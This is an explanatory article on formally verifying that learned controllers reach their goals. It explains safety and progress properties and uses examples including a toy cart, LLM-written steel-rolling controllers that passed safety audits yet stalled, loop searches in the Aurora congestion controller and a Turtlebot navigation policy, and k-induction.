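# Verifying that learned controllers reach their goals

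## What there is to verify when outputs cannot be listed

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures the state of a system and picks an action to steer it toward an objective. Thermostats and airliner autopilots are controllers. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a rolling mill, a spacecraft or a car. The controller and plant form a closed loop, since every action changes the state that the controller measures next. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses x(t) for the plant's state at time step t. The controller computes an action u(t) = π(x(t)), and the plant moves to state x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The function f represents the plant's physics, and the function π, the rule from states to actions, is the policy.

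Engineers traditionally wrote policies by hand. A learned controller gets its policy, often a neural network, from training or an automated search. The usual method is reinforcement learning. After each step, a program computes a number called the reward, which is higher the better things are going, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run tends to rise. Nothing in training specifies the right action, so the procedure has to try different ones. It also has to credit each action with consequences that arrive many steps later, because an action that lowers the reward now may lead to a state that earns more later.

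This kind of training can produce policies that no engineer would have thought of. But developers cannot predict the resulting controller's individual actions, and they still have to show that it will reach its objective without doing damage on the way.

### Checking against a list

Engineers ordinarily check critical software against written requirements. NASA requires managers of its more demanding software projects to maintain links in both directions between the requirements, design, code and tests. In its software handbook, NASA also advises developers to map each low-level function to the requirements it fulfils. NASA notes that a project can use a matrix of these links to show how it implemented and verified every safety-critical requirement.

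All this assumes that someone can specify the right output for each function. That is trivial for a function that converts feet to metres, but for a policy it would require knowing the right action in every state of the plant. A developer who knew that would usually not have needed to train the policy.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have stored a move for every position because there are far too many. Even with unlimited storage, a table of the moves they considered good would have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. To get stronger play, they had to give up predicting individual moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that the moves would tend to steer the game into positions that count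 as won under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local criterion", a requirement on where actions lead. Deep Blue searched through continuations during play and did not learn its policy from reward, but the developers of a trained policy are in much the same position. They also need what Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for, a way to tell a trustworthy assurance about distant results from a merely hopeful one.

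Aviation regulators have put the matter off for now. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, left reinforcement learning out of its first rule proposal on AI. The standards body EUROCAE lists its own analysis of the gap as a draft due in June 2027.

### A cart that stops short

A cart on a straight track gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Its position x is measured from the middle of the track, and the goal is to bring x within 0.05 of zero. The next position is x' = x + u, where u is the command. The policy sets u = -0.5x, so each command moves the cart half of the remaining distance to the middle. In theory, a cart that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, reaching the goal at the fifth step.

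Now suppose that the motor ignores commands smaller than 0.1 in size. From x = 1 the cart still moves to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The policy then outputs -0.0625, which the motor ignores, so the position and the next command stay the same and the cart remains at 0.125. It never leaves the interval from -1 to 1, but it never comes within 0.05 of zero either. The cart also fails to reach the goal from any other starting point outside it, because it moves only when it is at least 0.2 from zero, and halving that distance leaves it at least 0.1 away. A command of -0.1 would take the cart from 0.125 to 0.025, which is inside the goal, but the policy does not issue that command there. A run like this, which does nothing forbidden but never reaches the goal, is a stall.

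The reward may not reveal that the cart never reaches the middle. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance from the middle. Over its first hundred positions, the stalled cart collects -13.875, against -100 for a cart that never moves from x = 1. A developer who watched that total during training would see a large improvement and no sign that the cart never arrives. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that rewards without separate guarantees can produce unsafe or underperforming behavior, for instance when a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. They also argue that rewards are a clumsy way to describe tasks that unfold over time.

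### What a requirement can be about

Even without a list of correct actions, a developer can state several kinds of requirements, which differ in how much of the world they refer to.

The narrowest kind of property limits the output. For the cart, one could require that the command stay between -0.5 and 0.5 whenever the position is between -1 and 1. Checking this requires only the policy, not a model of the cart's physics. Given a neural network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, specialized tools can determine whether every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A policy that always outputs zero passes this test, so passing does not show that a policy achieves its objective.

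A limit on the resulting motion, such as keeping the cart between -1 and 1, also depends on the plant, so checking it requires reasoning about both f and π over many steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe training methods that accept requirements on a policy's actions but not on the state of the system. Meeting a limit on motion still doesn't show that the cart reaches its goal, since a cart that never moves meets it too.

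The parked cart and the stalled cart both fail only under an outcome requirement that the cart come within 0.05 of zero. Such a requirement does not specify the route. This is useful when the policy may find a better route than the designers know of, but it also means that looking at single actions is not enough to check the requirement.

The broadest kind of specification is a general rule of conduct, which is meant to hold whatever the current goal is and in situations nobody has listed. "Always leave room to stop" is such a rule for drivers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that a system acting across many domains needs a rule at least as broad as choosing actions whose consequences do not harm humans. They add that such a specification is effective only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions. That requirement seems too strict for a narrow controller. The cart's policy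 only multiplies by -0.5 and predicts nothing, but anyone with a correct model of the motor can work out the consequences for it. The harder part of a broad rule is saying in advance which states count as harm.

### Safety, progress and deadlines

Computer scientists classify requirements by how a run can violate them. The standard definitions come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). A run is an infinite sequence of states; if the program halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property when all of its runs are in the set.

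A safety property says that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right, so an observer can identify the point at which the violation occurs. Alpern and Schneider call the opposite kind a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. The liveness property that matters for a controller is that the run eventually reaches the goal, and "progress property" is a plainer name for it.

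Let G be the set of goal states and U the set of unsafe states. For the cart with the defective motor, G contains the positions within 0.05 of zero, and U contains the positions below -1 or above 1.

| Property | Condition on every run | Cart from x = 1 | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | x(t) is outside U for every t | holds | yes |
| Progress | x(t) is in G for some t | fails | no |
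| Deadline | x(t) is in G for some t ≤ T | fails for every T | yes |
| Reach-avoid | x(t) is in G for some t, and outside U for every t | fails | only by entering U |

The reach-avoid property combines a safety property with a progress property. This is not unusual, since Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Definitions of reach-avoid differ in their details. Mandal and colleagues set no time limit for arrival and require the system to avoid unsafe states forever. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, require arrival within a finite horizon T and do not restrict what the plant does afterwards. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, also use a fixed number of steps, but they call a system "safe" only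 if it also reaches its goal, which differs from Alpern and Schneider's use of the word.

A requirement to reach the goal within T steps is formally a safety property, because once T steps have passed without arrival, no continuation can satisfy it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a promise of something good within a certain time has many of the characteristics of safety, whereas the same promise without a time limit is a classic case of liveness. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to have a bounded wait in mind, without having fixed the bound, and often find a system unacceptable if nobody can bound the wait. But an unspecified bound does not help a tester, because it could always be longer than the test has run, so the developer has to specify a number.

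### What a finite test can show

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) write in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that a finite observation can falsify a property "always for safety, never for liveness".

A five-step test of the cart refutes the requirement that it arrive within five steps, and a single move to 1.2 would refute the requirement that it stay between -1 and 1. If the cart only has to arrive eventually, a tester can watch it sit at 0.125 for a million steps without refuting the requirement, because a sequence that continues with x = 0 satisfies it. The tester may have excellent grounds for thinking that the cart will never move again, but proving it takes knowledge of the loop as well as the record. If the position is the whole state, and the policy and motor always respond to the same state in the same way, then a position repeated from one step to the next proves that the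 cart will stay there.

A finite run can confirm progress in that run, such as a cart reaching its goal, but it provides little evidence about other starting points or loads. Developers make claims about a whole range of conditions, called the operating domain, which usually contains infinitely many starting states. Akinwande and colleagues write that testing a finite sample of these states is common in industry because it scales to almost any system, but that it cannot give a formal guarantee. Manganaris and colleagues say the same of falsification, the deliberate search for a failing case. Finding a failure is informative, but finding none does not show that none exists.

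### Sound and complete tools

A verification tool tries to check a property for all runs at once. It is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports every property that holds. Mandal and colleagues use Marabou, a network verifier that is both, so it returns either a proof or a counterexample.

For networks built from piecewise-linear parts, which are very common, the verification problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. This problem concerns only the network's response to an input at one moment. The direct way to extend it to a closed loop is to chain together one copy of the network for each time step, which soon becomes unmanageable. Complete verification may not always be possible for closed loops. Wang and colleagues point to the related problem of whether a linear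 system's trajectory ever hits a given plane, for which nobody knows if an algorithm could settle every case.

Many tools are therefore sound but not complete. They estimate the reachable set, which is the set of states the loop can be in at a given time. The estimate always contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. Suppose that after some step the cart's true positions all lie between -0.03 and 0.03, while the tool's estimate runs from -0.06 to 0.06. The estimate lies well within the limits of -1 and 1, so the tool can certify safety. But it extends beyond the goal region, so the tool cannot certify arrival, even though every cart has arrived. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method, which guarantees safety for the full set of starting states but then has to search for a smaller set from which it can also guarantee that the plant reaches the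 goal. Akinwande and colleagues propose combining an overestimate computed forward from the start with an underestimate computed backward from the goal. If the forward set fits inside the backward set, arrival is certain. They have not yet published measurements of how well this scales.

A sound proof may also fail to apply to the real cart if the f it uses is inaccurate. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rest on an invariance argument. For the cart, this argument is easy. If the position is between -1 and 1, the next position is either the same or half of it, so it is also between -1 and 1. Liveness proofs need a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. For the cart on paper, this can be the distance from the middle. While the cart is more than 0.05 away, each step shortens the distance by more than 0.025, so from x = 1 it must come within 0.05 of the middle in at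 most 38 steps (it takes five). A function of the state that carries such an argument is called a certificate. With the real motor, the safety argument still holds, but the liveness argument fails at 0.125, where the distance stops shrinking.

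## Steel-rolling programs that were proved safe and still stalled

A controller for a simulated steel mill stalled much as the cart did. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and refine controllers for hot steel rolling. An automated audit then proved three safety properties for all 174 programs it checked. The best program still left some jobs unfinished. On one, it stalled 3.4 mm short of the target thickness without breaking any of the three properties.

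These controllers are learned in the sense that an automated search found them, but each is a short Python function that an engineer can read, not a neural network. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had already evolved readable controllers in simulation this way.

The steel study's lead author works for Juna.ai, a Berlin start-up that develops autonomous AI for industrial process control, according to the website Invest in Berlin. The company trains its own models by reinforcement learning (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He therefore has a commercial interest in automated control, although the stall counts against the study's own best program.

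### The task and the search

In hot rolling, a heated slab passes repeatedly between rollers that squeeze it thinner. For each pass, the controller chooses a height reduction (0 to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), a waiting time of 1 to 120 seconds and one of seven rolling speeds. It receives ten numbers: the current and target values of thickness, grain size and temperature, the latest rolling force and torque, the mill's limit on a single reduction, and the number of passes so far. A run ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes. The simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so such a pass counts toward the 25 without thinning the slab.

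The simulator also gives the controller a mask, a list of the reductions that it may choose. If h is the current thickness, g the target and L the mill's limit, a reduction r is on the list only if

r ≤ min(L, 0.7h, h − g).

A pass may not exceed the mill's limit, remove more than 70% of the slab's thickness, or take the slab below its target thickness. Reductions come in tenths of a millimetre, so the largest one allowed is the smallest of these three limits, rounded down to a tenth.

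The reward has five parts. The controller loses 5 points for every pass. It gains or loses points for bringing the grain size closer to its target, and gets between -5 and 10 points for how well a reduction uses the mill's capacity, with a penalty for exceeding the force or torque limit. It can also earn two bonuses at the end, of up to 25 points each, for accurate grain size and accurate temperature. No part directly rewards reaching the target thickness, though a run that never reaches it loses 125 points from the per-pass penalty alone.

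In each round of the search, the language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs) proposed strategies, picked one and wrote it as a program. The simulator ran the program on eight jobs and returned the scores, broken down by part, and whether each job had finished. The model used this feedback in the next round. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 searches with 730 rounds in total. They also ran two campaigns that restarted the search on a fixed schedule.

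The eight jobs were variations on a standard one, which rolls a slab from 100 to 10 mm, refines its grains from 200 to 12 micrometres and cools it from 1373 to 1173 kelvin, with a limit of 30 mm per pass. Each variation changed one aspect:

- thickness, to 90 → 5 mm or 110 → 15 mm
- grain size, to 100 → 5 or 500 → 25 micrometres
- the limit per pass, to 20 or 50 mm
- temperature, to 1273 → 1073 or 1523 → 1273 kelvin

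The thinnest target in the search was therefore 5 mm.

The best program averaged 55.5 points on these jobs, and only one of the 52 searches found it. A simple controller that Siboni and colleagues wrote by hand for comparison averaged 41.0. It takes 80% of the limit on each pass until the slab is close to its target, then sets the last reduction from the thickness that remains. It always waits ten seconds and picks the speed from a short table of temperature errors. On a wider grid of 81 jobs that varied the same four aspects, the program scored 60.9 and the hand-written controller 46.7. Most of the gain came from temperature, where the average error fell from 38.8 to 7.7 kelvin. The hand-written controller is deliberately crude, and Siboni and colleagues warn that better engineering could narrow the gap.

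### What the audit proved

The audit checked each program against eleven specifications.

| Group | Requirements | Why a stalled program can meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (3) | The reduction never takes the slab below target, never exceeds the mill's limit and is never negative | A reduction of zero meets all three |
| Monotonicity (3) | A thicker slab gets a larger reduction, smaller grains a longer wait, higher force a lower speed | They compare outputs and set no minimum |
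| Responsiveness (3) | The reduction varies with thickness, the wait with temperature or grain size, the speed with force or temperature | The output has to vary somewhere, not everywhere |
| Consistency (2) | The same input gives the same output, and small changes of input cause no jumps | Repeating a useless output is consistent |

For the safety group, the audit used Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or shows that none exist. The audit tool translates the Python program into such conditions and adds the condition that the property is false. If no permitted input satisfies all of them, the program cannot break the property on any permitted input.

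The proofs depend very little on the programs. The tool replaces the mask with its largest allowed value and shows that every reduction up to that value is safe. A reader can check this by hand, because if r is at most min(L, 0.7h, h − g), then r is at most L and the new thickness h − r is at least g. The simulator also forces each output into the mask before the pass begins. All 174 programs therefore have the three properties for the same reason, and so would a program that picked allowed reductions at random. The result is useful to a mill owner who worries about ruined slabs, but it is about the mask and does not distinguish a good program from a bad one.

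The safety proved is also narrow, because the specifications cover the reduction that a program requests, not the resulting force and torque on the rollers. On the grid of 81 jobs, the best program exceeded the torque limit 11 times and the force limit twice. The hand-written controller exceeded the two limits four times in total.

Random testing covered what the solver could not prove. The test suite calls a program on 200 random inputs and seven hand-picked ones, and checks that it returns a well-formed, allowed action without crashing. In two of the hand-picked inputs, the slab is close to its target thickness. One has a slab at 10.1 mm with a target of 10 mm, and the other has 0.5 mm remaining. The mill would ignore every reduction that the mask allows in these two states, but a program that returns any of them still passes, because the tests don't check what the action does to the slab.

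### How the best program stalls

Siboni and colleagues also ran the programs on 42 jobs outside the range of the search. These included thicker slabs (130 to 150 mm), thinner and thicker targets (2 to 4 mm and 20 to 40 mm), mills with tighter or looser limits, new combinations of temperatures or grain sizes, and six jobs that changed everything at once. The best program failed to finish 5 of the 42 jobs, while the hand-written controller failed to finish 2.

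The trouble can be followed on a job with a target of 2 mm:

1. After a number of passes the slab is 5.400015 mm thick, so 3.400015 mm remains.
2. The mask rounds this down, which makes 3.4 mm the largest allowed reduction.
3. The program has a finishing branch for a slab whose remaining thickness fits within the limit. Here the remainder is 0.000015 mm too large, and the program stays in its ordinary branch.
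4. The ordinary branch requests a reduction of 0.5 mm.
5. The mill ignores the request because it is below 1 mm. The slab is still 5.400015 mm thick, and the program keeps making requests that the mill ignores until the 25 passes run out.

The excess in the third step is 15 nanometres, far less than a gauge on a rolling mill could detect. The 0.5 mm in the fourth step fits the published code. In its ordinary branch, the program requests a reduction of 1 − e^(−s) times the current thickness, where s measures how hard to squeeze the steel. The gentlest setting, used when the grains have already reached their target size, is s = 0.1, a reduction of about 9.5%. That is 4.8 mm on a 50 mm slab but only 0.51 mm on this one. Below a thickness of about 10 mm, the mill ignores every request made at the gentlest setting, and the program then relies on its finishing branch to get the slab to the target.

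As with the cart, the policy's output is too small for the machinery to act on. Any reduction of 1 to 3.4 mm would have been allowed and would have made the slab thinner.

Two of the eleven specifications nearly catch this. If the finishing branch removes all the remaining thickness, a slab 15 nanometres thicker gets a much smaller reduction, which breaks the rules that thicker slabs get larger reductions and that reductions must not jump. But random testing would reveal this only if it sampled both sides of a very narrow boundary. The audit also covered only targets between 5 and 15 mm, so it excluded the 2 mm job.

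The problem doesn't show in the average reward either, even on the shifted jobs. On the six with thin targets, the best program averaged -17.2 points and the hand-written controller 33.1. But the best program did much better on other jobs, such as those on mills with tight limits, where it averaged 84.5 against 32.5. Over all 42 jobs it came out ahead, 41.8 to 37.2, so a developer who ranked the two by average reward would choose the one that leaves more jobs unfinished. A single job not finished within 25 passes is enough to refute the claim that the best program finishes every job. However, the jobs are few and hand-picked, so the best program's 5 failures and the hand-written controller's 2 can't be used to estimate how often either would fail in a working mill.

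### Adding a progress rule

Siboni and colleagues conclude that the specifications must also cover progress, and they propose a one-line rule requiring a program to remove at least 1 mm per pass. This excludes the request for 0.5 mm. The rule is easy to check because, like the safety properties, it concerns a single output. A progress proof can also use the fact that the remaining thickness falls by at least 1 mm with every pass.

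However, a program can obey the rule and still miss the deadline. Removing exactly 1 mm per pass obeys the rule, but rolling a slab from 100 to 2 mm then takes 98 passes. The run ends after 25 passes, when the slab is still 75 mm thick.

The rule also has a smaller gap near the target thickness. Once less than 1 mm remains to be removed, the mask allows no reduction that the mill will carry out, so the rule can only apply while at least 1 mm is left. A program with 3.4 mm to go can remove 2.5 mm under the rule and leave 0.9 mm that no allowed pass can take off. Unless the simulator accepts a slab 0.9 mm too thick as finished, the program stalls, and this stall is worse because a better choice is no longer available.

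A rule that guarantees the deadline must account for the number of passes left. Suppose r mm must be removed in n passes. If the next pass removes at least r/n, then at most r(n − 1)/n remains for the other n − 1 passes, an average of at most r/n each. The required average therefore never rises, and the last pass must remove whatever is left. For the job from 100 to 2 mm, the first pass must remove at least 98/25, or 3.92 mm. The pass count is one of the program's ten inputs, so this rule too constrains each output separately. It would need adjusting for the rounding and the 1 mm minimum, and the mask would have to allow reductions of the required size. The argument also assumes that the rollers remove as much as the program specifies.

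### Errors in the audit tool

The audit tool also had defects, which Siboni and colleagues report in an appendix. One defect had produced false proofs for 63 programs.

A correct solver can still contribute to a false proof, because it works on a translation of the program. The translator for these audits handles ordinary arithmetic and if-statements but not some operations on arrays. Siboni and colleagues describe a program that outputs zero when almost nothing remains to be removed, and otherwise looks up its reduction in an array. The translator can handle only the part that outputs zero. If it used that part alone, the solver would prove things about a program that always outputs zero. The tool is supposed to discard the output in such a case and leave the property to random testing.

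A claim that a tool is sound has to cover the translator as well as the solver. Errors in either are less of a risk for the three safety properties than for the others, because the argument from the mask fits in two lines and anyone can check it without the tool. A progress proof for a program with many branches would be much harder to check that way.

Programs from one of the restarted searches crashed in five runs with a limit of 60 mm, because they looked up a reduction beyond the end of a list that stops at 50 mm. The audit had covered only limits up to 50 mm. These five runs were left out of the results for the shifted jobs.

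### Choosing a program for each job

Simulating a job takes well under a second, so a mill need not rely on one program. Siboni and colleagues built small portfolios by repeatedly adding the program that most improved the portfolio's best score on each job, averaged over all jobs. This favours programs that do well on jobs where the others do badly. For a new job, the simulator runs every program in the portfolio and keeps the best result. A stalled run loses so many points that a program that finishes will usually beat it.

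A portfolio of four programs reduced the failures on the shifted jobs. The average rose from -17.2 for the best program alone to 49.1 on the thin targets, and from 41.8 to 58.7 over all 42 jobs. The four were chosen on the grid of 81 ordinary jobs, without using the shifted ones. The portfolio did less well on the six jobs where everything changed at once, averaging 53.6 against 59.5 for the hand-written controller. Choosing from the entire pool would have given 76.4 on those six.

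This approach establishes progress one job at a time. It requires showing that some program finishes the next job, without a proof that any one program finishes every job. When the starting state is known and the simulator is deterministic, a single run of at most 25 passes shows whether a program finishes. That result applies to the simulated slab. A difference of 15 nanometres was enough to send the best program into the wrong branch, and a real slab will differ from the simulated one by much more than that. Siboni and colleagues tested the programs with noisy measurements, but on only three jobs, none with a target below 5 mm, and with nine runs per noise level. A mill could reduce the risk by measuring the slab after every pass and simulating the rest of the job from that measurement.

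## Searching for endless loops in congestion control and robot navigation

A mill's next job can be simulated because the slab is known in advance and the run ends after 25 passes. But a program that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet may run indefinitely, and network conditions can change at any moment. What a robot will encounter in an unfamiliar room is also unknown in advance. Both can fail by continuing to act without making progress. In 2021 and 2022, Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his co-authors published two studies that searched for such failures across all permitted starting states at once.

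### A learned sender

Congestion control means sending data fast enough to use a link's capacity but not so fast that it overloads the link. When a computer sends too fast, packets queue up, which raises the latency (the time a packet takes to get through), and once the queue is full, the network drops packets. Aurora is a learned congestion controller whose neural network has only 48 neurons. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) examines Aurora with a tool called whiRL.

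Aurora's network has 30 inputs, which are three measurements for each of the last ten sending rates:

- the latency ratio, which is the latency divided by the lowest latency so far
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived
- the latency gradient, which indicates whether latency is rising or falling

The network has one output. Aurora raises its rate if the output is positive, lowers it if the output is negative and keeps it if the output is zero.

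The solver behind whiRL could not handle the smooth activation functions in Aurora's neurons, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear ones and retrained the network. Their results apply to this retrained network, whose rewards were similar to the original's.

In congestion control, progress means that the sender eventually takes a needed action, since it has no destination to reach. For example, if latency stays near its minimum and no packets are lost, Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate. The set G contains the states in which it raises the rate.

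### One copy of the network per step

To search for a run that never visits G, whiRL uses bounded model checking. The user picks a number k, and the tool looks for k states x₁, …, xₖ that meet four conditions:

1. x₁ is a permitted starting state.
2. Each state can follow from the one before it.
3. None of the states is in G.
4. xₖ is the same as one of the earlier states.

The fourth condition makes a finite run evidence about an infinite one, because a deterministic policy that returns to an earlier state can repeat the loop forever.

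whiRL puts k copies of the network side by side and treats them as one large network. It then adds constraints that tie the inputs of each copy to the inputs and output of the previous one. For Aurora, the main constraint is that the ten-step history shifts by one place and gains a new entry. whiRL passes the query to Marabou, the network verifier that Mandal and colleagues also use. If Marabou shows that the query has no solution, there is no loop within k states. There may still be a longer one, so Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

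*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) had already copied networks in this way, for networks with a memory. Its specifications include formulas of the form "C₂ holds within k time steps and C₁ holds up to then". If C₂ describes the goal and C₁ the safe states, this is a reach-avoid property with a deadline.

The cart with the faulty motor is a very small example. For k = 2, a solution to the query is two positions, both more than 0.05 from the middle, where the second follows from the first and equals it. The motor ignores every command smaller than 0.1, so any position between 0.05 and 0.2 is a solution. The loop has length one because a single step leads back to the same state.

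The result depends on which starting states the query allows. If the cart may only start at x = 1, the search finds nothing for k = 2, 3 or 4, then finds the loop at k = 5, with the positions 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start from any state, reasoning that a sender should cope with whatever has just happened on the network.

### What the search found in Aurora

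Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora under two kinds of conditions. In excellent conditions, latency stays within 1% of its minimum and every packet arrives. Under heavy loss, latency is just as low but at least half of the packets are lost, which can happen on a link with little room for a queue.

| Conditions | What Aurora should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change its rate | No loop for k up to 10 |
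| Excellent | Eventually raise its rate | Loop at k = 2 |
| Heavy loss | Lower its rate at once | Violation at k = 1 |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower its rate | No loop for k up to 8, no answer for 9 and 10 |

The loop in the second row is a stall. On a network in excellent condition, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. Aurora's 30 inputs describe latency and loss but not the rate itself, so the inputs can loop while the rate is still falling and the controlled system is not in a loop.

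The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because Aurora could violate that requirement only by outputting exactly zero at every step of a loop. Even a controller that keeps lowering its rate satisfies it.

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran the four checks during a training run of seven episodes. Aurora already met the same two requirements after the first episode as it did at the end, and it never met the other two. The researchers suspect that the reward is the cause, since it may penalize a few failures so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid those but not others.

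### From a bounded search to a proof

A search that finds no loop for k up to 8 doesn't rule out a loop at k = 9. A method called k-induction can turn a search of fixed length into a proof about runs of any length.

To prove a safety property, k-induction uses two checks. The solver first searches for a violation among the first k states of any run. It then searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere in the state space, that all satisfy the property but lead to a state that violates it. If it finds neither, the property always holds, because the first k states satisfy it and every later state follows k states that satisfy it.

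Suppose the cart starts at 1 and we want to prove that it never stops between 0.15 and 0.2. With k = 1 the second check fails, because a cart at 0.35 would move to 0.175. With k = 2 it still fails, because a cart at 0.7 would move to 0.35 and then to 0.175. With k = 3 it passes, because such a sequence would have to begin between 1.2 and 1.6, which is off the track. The first three positions of the real run, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, also satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete. The longer sequences help by excluding positions such as 0.35, which the cart never reaches from 1.

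A single check is enough to verify progress. The solver searches for k consecutive states, starting from any state, that are all outside the goal set G. If no such sequence exists, every run reaches a goal state within its first k states. This takes at most k − 1 steps, which meets the deadline of k steps.

With a sound motor, the cart passes this check at k = 6, since five halvings bring it within 0.03125 of the middle from anywhere on the track. This gives a deadline of five steps, much tighter than the 38 from the shrinking distance. The cart fails at k = 5 because of the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625. With the faulty motor, it fails for every k, since a cart at 0.125 can produce a sequence of any length.

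A later version of whiRL added k-induction and proved safety and liveness properties of networking controllers that could not be proved before. However, the k-induction check may fail on a sequence of states that no real run visits. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with an invariant, a condition that holds in every starting state and remains true after every step. The solver can then ignore states that violate it.

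### A robot that turns on the spot

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied loop search to the Turtlebot 3, a wheeled research robot less than 20 cm tall. The robot has to reach a target without hitting anything and has no map of the room. Its policy has nine inputs: seven laser readings of the distance to the nearest obstacle (up to one metre), the angle to the target and the distance to the target. The laser beams are 30 degrees apart and cover the half-circle ahead. At each step the robot moves forward 5 cm or turns 30 degrees left or right.

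The reward at each step is three times the distance gained toward the target, minus 0.001. Reaching the target adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1. Training counts each step's reward 1% less than the one before, so a robot that turns on the spot forever loses at most 0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1. That is a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision, although the robot also misses the reward for arriving.

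Without a map, Amir and colleagues could not write down the requirement that the robot reach its target. They settled for a weaker one, that it never gets stuck turning on the spot. They searched for three kinds of loop, all in places where the robot had room to move:

- turning right, then left, then right again, and so on, which takes two copies of the network
- turning left all the way round, which takes twelve copies
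- turning right all the way round, which also takes twelve

Passing all three checks does not show that the robot arrives. It could still drive in circles around the room.

The spacing of the beams makes these queries manageable. A turn of 30 degrees brings each beam to where its neighbour was pointing, so six of the seven readings carry over to the next step. Over a full turn, twelve distances describe the surroundings, and two more numbers give the angle and distance to the target. The solver searches over these 14 numbers rather than the 108 inputs of the twelve copies.

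Amir and colleagues also ran three single-step collision checks. In each, they placed an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, left the other directions clear, and tested whether the policy could still move the robot forward.

### Choosing among 780 policies

Amir and colleagues trained policies with three standard algorithms. DDQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring, while Reinforce and PPO learn a probability for each action. They kept 260 policies from each, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so there was little reason to prefer one to another by that measure.

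The solver found large differences between them:

| Policies with a counterexample, out of 260 | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Right-left loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full turns to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full turns to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed a collision check, and 26 of the remaining 28 failed a loop check. The two that passed both checks were trained with PPO.

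Amir and colleagues then compared how cautious the two policies were. They varied the distance to an obstacle straight ahead and looked for the shortest distance at which each policy might still move the robot forward. It was about 0.42 m for one policy and 0.88 m for the other. Caution also affects progress, because a robot that keeps nearly a metre from every obstacle cannot reach a target close to one. A developer who wanted short routes would pick the less cautious policy.

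Success rates of 96% are compatible with failures in 778 policies because the success rate measures how policies performed in the simulated rooms where they were trained, whereas the solver searches all combinations of readings for a single bad case. One loop disappeared in simulation when an extra obstacle stood 30 degrees to the robot's left. The changed reading led the policy to a different action, and the robot reached its target. Amir and colleagues also tested policies on a physical robot, which never returns to exactly the same readings, and confirmed that those the method had rejected still misbehaved.

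The counts for Reinforce and PPO may exaggerate the problem. These algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with learned probabilities, but Amir and colleagues removed the randomness before checking the policies. A robot that sometimes picks a less likely action can break out of a loop by chance. Eliyahu and colleagues mention this benefit, although their tool also handles only deterministic policies.

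A pass, however, does not rule out every failure. A policy gives every action a score and takes the highest. In the collision checks, Amir and colleagues counted a counterexample only if the score for moving forward won by a margin wider than 75% of those they had measured in ordinary runs. They did this to compare the three algorithms fairly, since each produces scores on a different scale. But most of the robot's decisions have smaller margins, so either of the two selected policies might still drive into an obstacle when moving forward scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. The loop checks required smaller margins, so a pass there is more informative.

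Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a gradient attack, which takes less computation than the solver. The attack starts from one input and adjusts it step by step toward a bad output. It found 1,421 violations, compared with the solver's 2,126, and it cannot prove that a policy has none.

Training for longer was not a reliable fix either. The researchers saved each policy at five stages of training, which gave 52 series per algorithm. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a policy stopped turning in circles at one stage and started again at a later one.

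### What a loop search misses

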